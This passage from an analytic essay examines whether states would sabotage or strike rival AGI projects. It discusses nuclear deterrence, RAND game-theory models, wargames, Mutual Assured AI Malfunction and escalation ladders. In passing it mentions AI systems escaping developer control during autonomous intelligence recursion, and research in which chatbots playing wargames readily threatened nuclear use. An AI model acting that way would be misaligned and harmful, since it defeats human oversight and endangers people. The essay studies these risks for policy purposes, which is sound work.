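The strongest reasons to attack depend on the idea that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence could dominate the others. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI will bring strategic surprise only if others can see its applications and armed forces have built them into their capabilities. That takes time, which a rival can use to respond.

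Better planning would not remove chance from war. In 1940 the German army won a great victory by attacking through the Ardennes forest. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* observes that Germany's opponents could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner and moved their forces. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

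Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the idea. James Fearon, whose theory of war appeared in the previous section, argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

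A country that wanted to escape this condition would need either to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or to stop the missiles and bombers that survived. Both tasks are extremely complex and cannot be tested under real conditions, so a government could run thousands of simulations and still not know whether its plan would work. The enemy can also adapt by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and finding other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival that had prepared its forces well. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help someone undermine the social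 cohesion of a whole country.

Those who expect superintelligence can reply that Fearon's list contains only countermeasures that people have thought of. A system far better than humans at science and strategy might find missile submarines by unknown methods, or get into command networks through people and equipment that everyone trusted. Hendrycks and colleagues take this prospect seriously enough to expect great powers to use force to prevent it. The disagreement is partly about which system each side has in mind, since human-level AGI would be much less likely than superintelligence to find such methods.

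Fearon's point about testing is the hardest to answer, because it holds however clever the attacker is. A leader told that a plan has a 98 percent chance of success would still be risking the loss of several cities, with no way to check the figure beforehand. But his argument does not rule out lesser conflicts. A country that cannot invade its rival could still use superior AI to win trade disputes, spy more effectively or prevail in a conventional war over a third country. The argument also gives no reassurance to a follower without nuclear weapons, which has much more to fear from a powerful neighbour with AGI.

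Mutual nuclear vulnerability discourages both the leader and the follower from attacking, provided their governments believe in it. The follower has less reason to fear conquest if its own nuclear weapons will still protect it, and the leader risks starting a nuclear war if it fires missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that political leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. Even if a disarming first strike with AGI isn't technically feasible, a government that fears one may attack first. An accurate assessment that AGI is not decisive can prevent war only if the leaders who fear such a strike hear the assessment and trust it.

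### Slow or fast development

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state's attempts to make itself safer leave others feeling less safe. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and this kind of uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in code and data that developers keep private. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, during which governments would be guessing at each other's progress. Faster development that rivals could follow through published test results and estimates of computing power would reduce the guesswork. AGI might then help governments foresee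 how an adversary would read a threat or a military exercise. She accepts that AGI could make errors and that authoritarian states might prefer secrecy.

Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Competition already tempts companies to cut corners on safety, he argues, and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them relax their safeguards if others do. Governments will face the same temptation in military uses. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that people cannot intervene before serious harm is done. Another could be an attack on a rival that seems close to neutralising its opponent's nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this second kind of war preemptive,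 although by the usual definitions it would be preventive. The Cold War became fairly stable only after governments spent years developing strategic ideas and talking to each other, but he warns that with AI the situation could change within weeks or months.

The bargaining theory gives Brundage some support, because sudden jumps in power are harder to settle by negotiation than gradual ones. It also gives Kreps some support, because a long period of guessing gives governments more chances to attack a project that does not exist. Kreps's fast race is safe only if rivals can watch each other's progress, and intense competition gives them reasons to hide it. Brundage also wants more transparency, through audits and the monitoring of large computing sites, so the two disagree mainly about whether governments can have both transparency and speed.

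### The CNAS study and the Chinese response

In August 2026 these questions moved from academic essays into a public quarrel. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what the United States and China might do as AGI approaches. Stokes leaves open whether AGI will arrive. He imagines a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and divides the competition into four phases:

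- both states are pursuing AGI
- one state is on the cusp of it
- one state has it and the other does not
- both have it.

By the logic of preventive attack, a follower has most reason to act at the cusp of AGI, when the leader is close to gaining an advantage but can't yet use it to defend itself. Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe it arriving. A government might then attack too late, or attack a system that was nowhere near AGI.

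Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might not always work, and the system would need to do valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. He examines economic growth, control over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects at home, and looks for limits to each. He also doubts that China is organised around a race to AGI. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese developers as it does Silicon Valley.

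The study nevertheless advises Washington to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its eight other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* made the advice sound much more like a call for war than the passages it quotes, which describe missiles and bombs as a final option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If China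 were the laggard, it would have the same reasons to attack American systems.

Doubts about whether AGI would bring dominance weaken the case for a strike. If a country needs years to turn AGI into power, its rival has time to copy the technology, build its own or negotiate. An exercise could show how little officials would know when deciding whether to strike, but rivals may see it as preparation for an attack.

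Many Chinese commentators did see it that way. Global Times, a state newspaper, said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Asia policy, had helped to found CNAS, and warned that the ideas could become official policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai outlet, reported the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Research Institute, under a headline that attributed the proposal to American anxiety.

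The overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 (2026) acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that discussing strikes so openly poisoned the atmosphere. It cited an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. These commentators' views do not show how Beijing would respond to an actual threat. If Chinese officials share them, though, the report has made American assurances harder to believe and given China more reason to protect and hide its data centres.

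## What do game-theory models and simulation games find?

The exercise Stokes recommends would add to the few existing formal models and simulation games about rivalry in advanced AI. The models are used to predict what two governments with given aims would do. In the games, people play the governments, and researchers record their choices. Only some of them let a player attack the rival's AI.

### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

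*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) models the approach to AGI as a contest between the United States and China. The simplest version is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage no matter what the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

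Invented payoffs show how this works. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and get 2, though each would get 4 if both cooperated.

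The result is the same whether "sabotage" means a corrupted training run, a missile strike or a ban on chip sales, as long as the payoffs stay in this order. In the table, sabotage always raises a country's payoff by 1, so an added loss of more than 1 would make cooperation the better choice for both countries. A missile strike is more likely than secret tampering to bring a loss that large.

Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition worse: "wonder weapons" that might come with a breakthrough in AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate. In the table above, for example, cooperation can last if each country cooperates until the other sabotages it and then sabotages forever, provided both value the next round at least a third as much as the present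 one.

Cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation can break down when a weapon could end the contest, because the threat does not deter a country that expects its rival to be unable to retaliate. Suppose each country values the next round at 90 percent of the present one. Permanent cooperation is then worth 40, while a single act of sabotage followed by endless mutual sabotage is worth 23. If that first act also brought a chance of permanent dominance worth 10 a round, a chance of about 24 percent would be enough to make sabotage worthwhile.

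Root's last version includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology. These dangers could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible, but only if each country believed that its own restraint reduced them. Otherwise, they would give it no reason to change course.

### The choice to accelerate

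Another RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), does not include sabotage. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

The first country to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for risks such as new weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, or war between great powers.

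Accelerating therefore improves a country's expected payoff, before the cost of the added risk, by

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The result depends on whether G is larger than c. As an invented example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so G = 0.2 × 80 = 16. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Choices | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | 66 | 56 |
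| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| The rival accelerates, it does not | 34 | 24 |

With a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would prefer the 60 they could get if both held back. With a cost of 20, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each still wants to accelerate if the other does, because it will bear the shared cost anyway and staying slow would only reduce its chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because neither country gains by switching alone when both are holding back or both are racing.

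Katzke and Futerman describe a similar situation when they call the race for superintelligence a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than G/c. If the cost is 20, that threshold is 16/20, or 80 percent. It falls to 50 percent only when the cost reaches 32. Two governments could therefore agree that a race is not worth the danger and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

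The size of the first-mover advantage can change the outcome. If the second country received 60 instead of 20, G would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would make mutual restraint stable. Fearon doubts that AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence, which in effect implies a smaller gap between A and B. Root's wonder weapons would widen the gap by increasing the reward for getting ahead. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that coming second might be better, because the second country could learn from the first. B would then exceed A, and neither country would want to accelerate.

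In the model, both countries assess the risks in the same way, but in reality they may not. Suppose American officials rate the danger at 20 and Chinese officials rate it at 10. China would accelerate regardless of what the United States did, and the United States would accelerate in response. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore achieve little.

### Why restraint gets harder near the end

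Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries receive smaller benefits from ordinary progress in AI. Let C be the benefit to each when both keep to the baseline, and F the benefit to a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to commit itself to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

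((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < C − F.

With G = 16 and c = 10, the left side is about 0.67 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A small advantage in everyday benefits is then enough to sustain restraint, and it might come from careful development producing more reliable products. If the chance is 50 percent, the left side rises to 6. The same two countries could therefore cooperate while AGI seemed distant and start to race as it came closer.

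Punishment makes cooperation easier. Suppose each country gets a benefit of 3 in a round when both keep to the baseline and 2 when both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. Without punishment, restraint fails even when AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, because a country that accelerates alone gains more in the meantime. Restraint holds at the same 10 percent chance if the punishment for accelerating is that both countries accelerate permanently afterward. It fails again if AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving in the next round, since there would probably be no time to punish a country that accelerated.

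In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country punishes a rival for accelerating by speeding up its own work, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction it would sabotage the rival. The punishment in the model works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways for governments to share information and check each other's commitments.

If sabotage is added to this model, both countries might slow down out of a shared fear of reckless development but still sabotage each other. Suppose a secret operation moves ten percentage points of the chance of being first from the victim to the attacker. With A − B at 80, the operation is worth 8 to the attacker, which can keep developing its own AI as carefully as before. The victim's reaction could remove this incentive. If c = 20 and the attack led both countries to accelerate, the attacker's payoff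 would drop from 60 to 48 even if it kept its ten-point advantage, before subtracting the cost of the operation.

These models help identify the assumption on which an argument depends. They cannot measure A, B or c, whose values determine whether the two countries race.

### Intelligence Rising

People in a simulation can lie, misunderstand one another or change their minds, unlike the players in these models. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to "radically transformative AI". It usually has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A full game takes four to five hours.

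*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An expert in eliciting judgements asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had noticed. The findings are therefore the facilitators' recollections, and some of the facilitators also wrote the paper.

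They recall that races often split the players into national blocs, with companies siding with their own governments. The losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Axios says that governments which fell behind "sometimes" did this. The pattern fits the follower's case for preventive attack, since the losers acted when the winner was about to gain its advantage, but "often" and "sometimes" don't give a rate that can be applied to real governments.

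Hacking was widespread well before that point, mostly for espionage. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events in the games, which fits the idea that a follower may prefer copying a leader's AI to sabotaging it. Players also sometimes used force before then, mostly over Taiwan. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

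Other results are harder to reconcile with the RAND models. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, leaving several powerful actors, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume a single winner. A government that expected a tie would have less to gain from racing or sabotage. The players did reach agreements to slow down and work on safety, but they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

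Over the four years, the facilitators became much more worried that fear about AI could lead to direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to regard a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical.

The game's design limits what these results can prove. Its creators wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and built it around race-like conditions, so it is not surprising that players raced. A player who starts a war in the last half hour also faces no consequences afterwards, whereas a real government would. When a game has a known end, there may be no later round in which anyone can punish an attack, and Abraham and colleagues note that rational players in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length defect from the start.

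The results also depend on how well the players understand the leaders they portray. The facilitators noticed that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders are at least as doubtful.

### Crises with a script

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants face an acute crisis for American security or the American economy that also marks a step towards transformative AI. A facilitator plays the US National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. The exercises can help the United States prepare, but they cannot show how Beijing would react to a threat because they simulate only American deliberations.

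The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has run crisis games about the United States, China and Taiwan. According to its archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), participants from government, the armed forces, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool as the crisis grew.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a player's account of a later Hoover game, set in May 2026. The player's team acted as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The team agreed on condition that a human gave the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, which brought China and the United States close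 to war.

The malfunction was scripted, so it is no evidence of how often such a system would fail. The players' caution is more informative. Every group kept a human in control, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. But the AI in this game was a weapon that players could use, and the account describes no attack on a rival's AI, so it offers little evidence about preventive sabotage.

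James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in the same article, argues that if the United States used AI so much better than China that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. A game could test this by giving one side a clear lead in AI, which the Hoover scenario does not appear to have done.

### The CSIS experiment

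The closest thing to such a test is a pair of 2023 exercises described in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Purple followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

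CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both groups had the same information about the military balance and faced the same attacks, but only one had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The study therefore tested the effect of having that estimate, although it sometimes describes its results as the effect of different "levels" of AI. It cannot show whether players would attack a rival because its AI was better than theirs.

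Most comparisons between players who knew Purple's capabilities and players who did not showed no statistically significant difference. In the first round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and their responses were similarly severe on average, though the mix differed somewhat. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know chose medium-strength responses more often (60 percent of their choices, against 36 percent), partly to find out what Purple could do.

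Only the third round produced a significant difference between players who knew Purple's AI capabilities and those who did not. After Purple made large conventional attacks, the players who knew chose limited strikes in return. Those who did not know responded more aggressively, though without nuclear weapons, because they thought a stronger blow might end the fighting sooner. This gives some support to the view that secrecy about AI is dangerous once a war has started, but the first round gave no sign that secrecy would start one.

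The players also discussed whether to attack the computers that Purple's military AI relied on. Those who knew its capabilities were wary of hitting large data hubs, which often share sites with energy and telecommunications equipment. They feared that civilian deaths would draw both countries into a larger war, and instead looked for ways to confuse the AI that advised Purple's leaders. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities preferred to strike its conventional weapons. The difference in targets between the two groups was not significant, but the players' reasoning suggests that experienced officials might hesitate to bomb a data centre even in wartime.

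With so few players, knowledge could have had an effect without producing a statistically significant difference. If each group had about 15 people, a test would usually miss a real difference as large as 30 percent of one group making a choice versus 60 percent of the other. The one positive result could also be due to chance, because CSIS reported about six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The players also talked to each other, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole group.

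CSIS acknowledges the small sample and calls for more players, including more from outside the United States. It also suggests games in which the rival has either no AI capability or greater capability. To test the case for preventive attack, a game would have to vary the size of the rival's lead and let players sabotage the rival's AI before war began.

### More games, and artificial players

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic wargames from those meant for teaching or exploration. Like a scientific experiment, an analytic game controls the variables, runs many times and tests particular hypotheses. By that standard, Intelligence Rising is mainly exploratory, while the CSIS exercises have an experimental design but too few runs.

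AI models could play many more games than busy officials can, but they may not behave like officials. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes research from King's College London in which chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were very willing to threaten nuclear war and use tactical nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, found similar behaviour when chatbots played her games. Other researchers have found that different instructions make the models less aggressive. War on the Rocks calls for researchers to calibrate AI players before relying on them. Otherwise, the results of even a thousand automated games about attacking a rival's data centre might mainly reflect the instructions the models were given.

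## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a widely debated way to manage the incentive to sabotage a rival's AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the other's retaliation.

The proposal predicts that governments will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, so a state that understands this already has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default condition. They advise making it more stable, since sabotage without understood limits could grow into a war. Delaney notes that several responses to the proposal confused the prediction with the advice. A government could accept the prediction and still want to escape the standoff rather than stabilize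 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. But a later defence of the proposal, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), says disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation without human help.

### The argument

The reasoning behind the prediction has three steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it.
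2. AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect.
3. A state that bids for dominance through AI can therefore expect its rivals to disrupt the project, and that expectation can deter the bid.

A developer that kept control of a superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think this speed would matter more than any single weapon. They doubt that Russia, for example, would believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If the developer lost control, the AI would endanger even the developer's allies.

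The United States and China are only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that one of them could get far ahead through intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A developer that no longer needed people for research might expand the work so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive. Control would also be weakest at that point, because people would be checking very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

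The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt relies on how companies build AI today, with exposed data centres, few chip suppliers and lax security. Hendrycks and Khoja add that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would fall behind competitors that spent the same time and money on their models. The argument is about the near term and weakens if protection gets cheaper.

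The argument also depends on governments recognising the danger and being willing to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers already routinely watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Leaders would then have the means to act, but would still have to decide to use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless AI work, though they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change that.

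Delaney uses the argument to make a forecast, with China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

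### Why disruption has to be "assured"

The threat works mainly through denial. Suppose success is worth V to a state, the project costs C, and rivals would wreck it with probability s. Starting the project is worthwhile only if

(1 − s)V > C.

In an invented example where a project would be worth V = 100 to a state and cost C = 20, the threat of sabotage deters the state only if s, the probability that sabotage succeeds, is above 0.8. Protecting the site might cut s to 0.6, but if it also raised the cost to 50, the project would still not be worthwhile, because its expected value before costs would be only 40.

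If the state valued success at 1,000, it would start the project unless s was above 0.98. If states believe that superintelligence brings world dominance, rivals have a stronger reason to attack, but the leading state is also much harder to deter.

### The escalation ladder

The escalation ladder has five levels: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and broader hostilities that could include threats to assets unrelated to AI. Espionage comes first because a government has to know which projects are dangerous. The government escalates only if milder steps fail. The highest level threatens punishment as well as denial, since the rival could lose much more than its AI project.

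Hendrycks and Khoja see the ladder partly as a way to communicate. Governments can use mild interference to show a rival that they object to its work and may go further, which leaves time to negotiate. If the rival protects its sites, refuses inspections and continues the work, other governments learn that it is determined to get ahead and have a better case for stronger action. But a developer might also protect its sites because it fears theft, so better security is not clear proof of aggressive aims.

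Intelligence recursion is the main red line. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, but they don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, but that is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to start with some ambiguity and clarify their limits through regular talks.

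### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Nuclear deterrence also had to be maintained. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar measures to maintain deterrence over AI, including restraint in fortifying data centres.

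"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments clarify the escalation ladder in advance. If each side knows what the other is likely to do at each stage, it is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure, to make it easier to keep a conflict limited. However, a government might be more willing to attack a remote data centre because few people would die.

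Transparency and inspection would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Inspectors could check where chips are, and an AI inspector could examine confidential code on site at a data centre and report only whether the developer was following the rules. The threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to accept inspections, since a rival that can see a project is harmless has less reason to attack it.

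Joint off-switches would let governments stop a dangerous project without wrecking it. Each government would need to trust that the switch would work in a crisis and that the other side would not use it merely to gain time.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the most basic form of MAIM needs no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Spies and hackers alone can maintain the predicted default condition, but the recommended inspections and shared switches are much more demanding because they require rivals to cooperate.

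### Is a stable standoff worth seeking?

Delaney compares three outcomes: a standoff that leads to nuclear war, one that leads to a joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. The value of the last two depends on the chance of making superintelligence safe and on how good the resulting future would be. A slowdown would give more time to make it safe and lead to a future shared with China, while a race would lead to one dominated by the United States.

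To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shared future is worth 80, an American-dominated one 100, and nuclear war or unsafe superintelligence 0. If the chance of safe superintelligence is 70 percent with a slowdown and 50 percent with a race, the slowdown has an expected value of 56 and the race 50. The standoff is then the better choice only if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 11 percent. If a race had only a 20 percent chance of producing safe superintelligence, the standoff would be better even with a 60 percent chance of war. People who agree about how governments will behave could therefore still disagree strongly about whether to encourage MAIM.

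### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they used the nuclear comparison to explain the idea and that their argument depends on features of AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The victim strikes back after a nuclear attack | Rivals act before a dangerous AI project is finished |
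| What is at risk | Whole societies | Mainly the AI project |
| Retaliation | Essential | Not needed |
| Identifying the attacker | Needed, so that the victim can strike back at the right country | Not needed for the basic threat |
| Intended duration | No fixed end | Some years |

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, most such sabotage would be preventive rather than preemptive, and the original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage".

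Proponents of MAIM argue that it does not depend on attribution, the ability to identify an attacker, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason to hold back, whoever might be responsible. This is right for deterrence by denial, but MAIM's escalation ladder is also meant to warn rivals, and a warning achieves little if the victim thinks the damage was an accident or blames the wrong country.

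The timing matters because a state that waits for its rival to finish may have no effective response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point with a formula for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if its prize is greater than

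(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With invented values of D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of success, and more than 910 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the loser of a race to AGI has no credible second strike. A leader that controlled its AGI would dominate every field, and if it lost control, the follower would suffer too. MAIM tries to solve this problem by imposing the penalty earlier, while the leader's project is unfinished and the follower can still damage it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the follower has less need to act so early.

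The threat of retaliation could also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully because each threatens to retaliate if another attacks its essential AI infrastructure.

### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call their version of the standoff "Threat of Sabotage" and are unsure whether it would be stable. They judge this mainly by whether rivals could detect and stop a project within its breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If the breakout time were six months, and rivals took four months to find the project and three to disable it, they would be a month too late.

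Governments could improve their chances by watching each other more closely. The Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, is one precedent. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as countries destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements to track AI chips and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

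Technical progress could undo these measures. A little extra training on an existing model is much harder to notice than a huge new training run. AI systems that can do AI research might also make breakout times very short, even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to verify that they had done so.

Barnett and Scher compare this regime with three alternatives. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue developing AI with little government intervention. In "US National Project", the American government races for control of advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually do so. They rate the risks as follows.

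| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. They rate Threat of Sabotage better than a national project on loss of control because the threats would slow development. But even if the United States and China stopped seeking dominance over each other, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

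### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can move to a more stable system with better verification. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still cited the 2025 version of the proposal.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that several governments could eventually supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and share the benefits. Barnett and Scher would instead use the monitoring and cooperation developed during the standoff to build an off-switch, then halt frontier development until researchers could show that continuing was safe, which might take decades.

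## How long would an attack delay a rival?

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage can hold off superintelligence for some years, which is possible only if sabotage would delay its victim substantially. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, so delay may be the most an attacker can expect. One estimate comes from a quantitative model of military strikes on AI hardware, whose author concludes in a summary posted on an online forum that even extensive attacks would set a country back by roughly one to five years.

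### How the model measures delay

The strike model uses "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many calculations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author starts with a target, which is the amount of effective compute a country would need to train an AI of a given ability. The targets, including one for superintelligence, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

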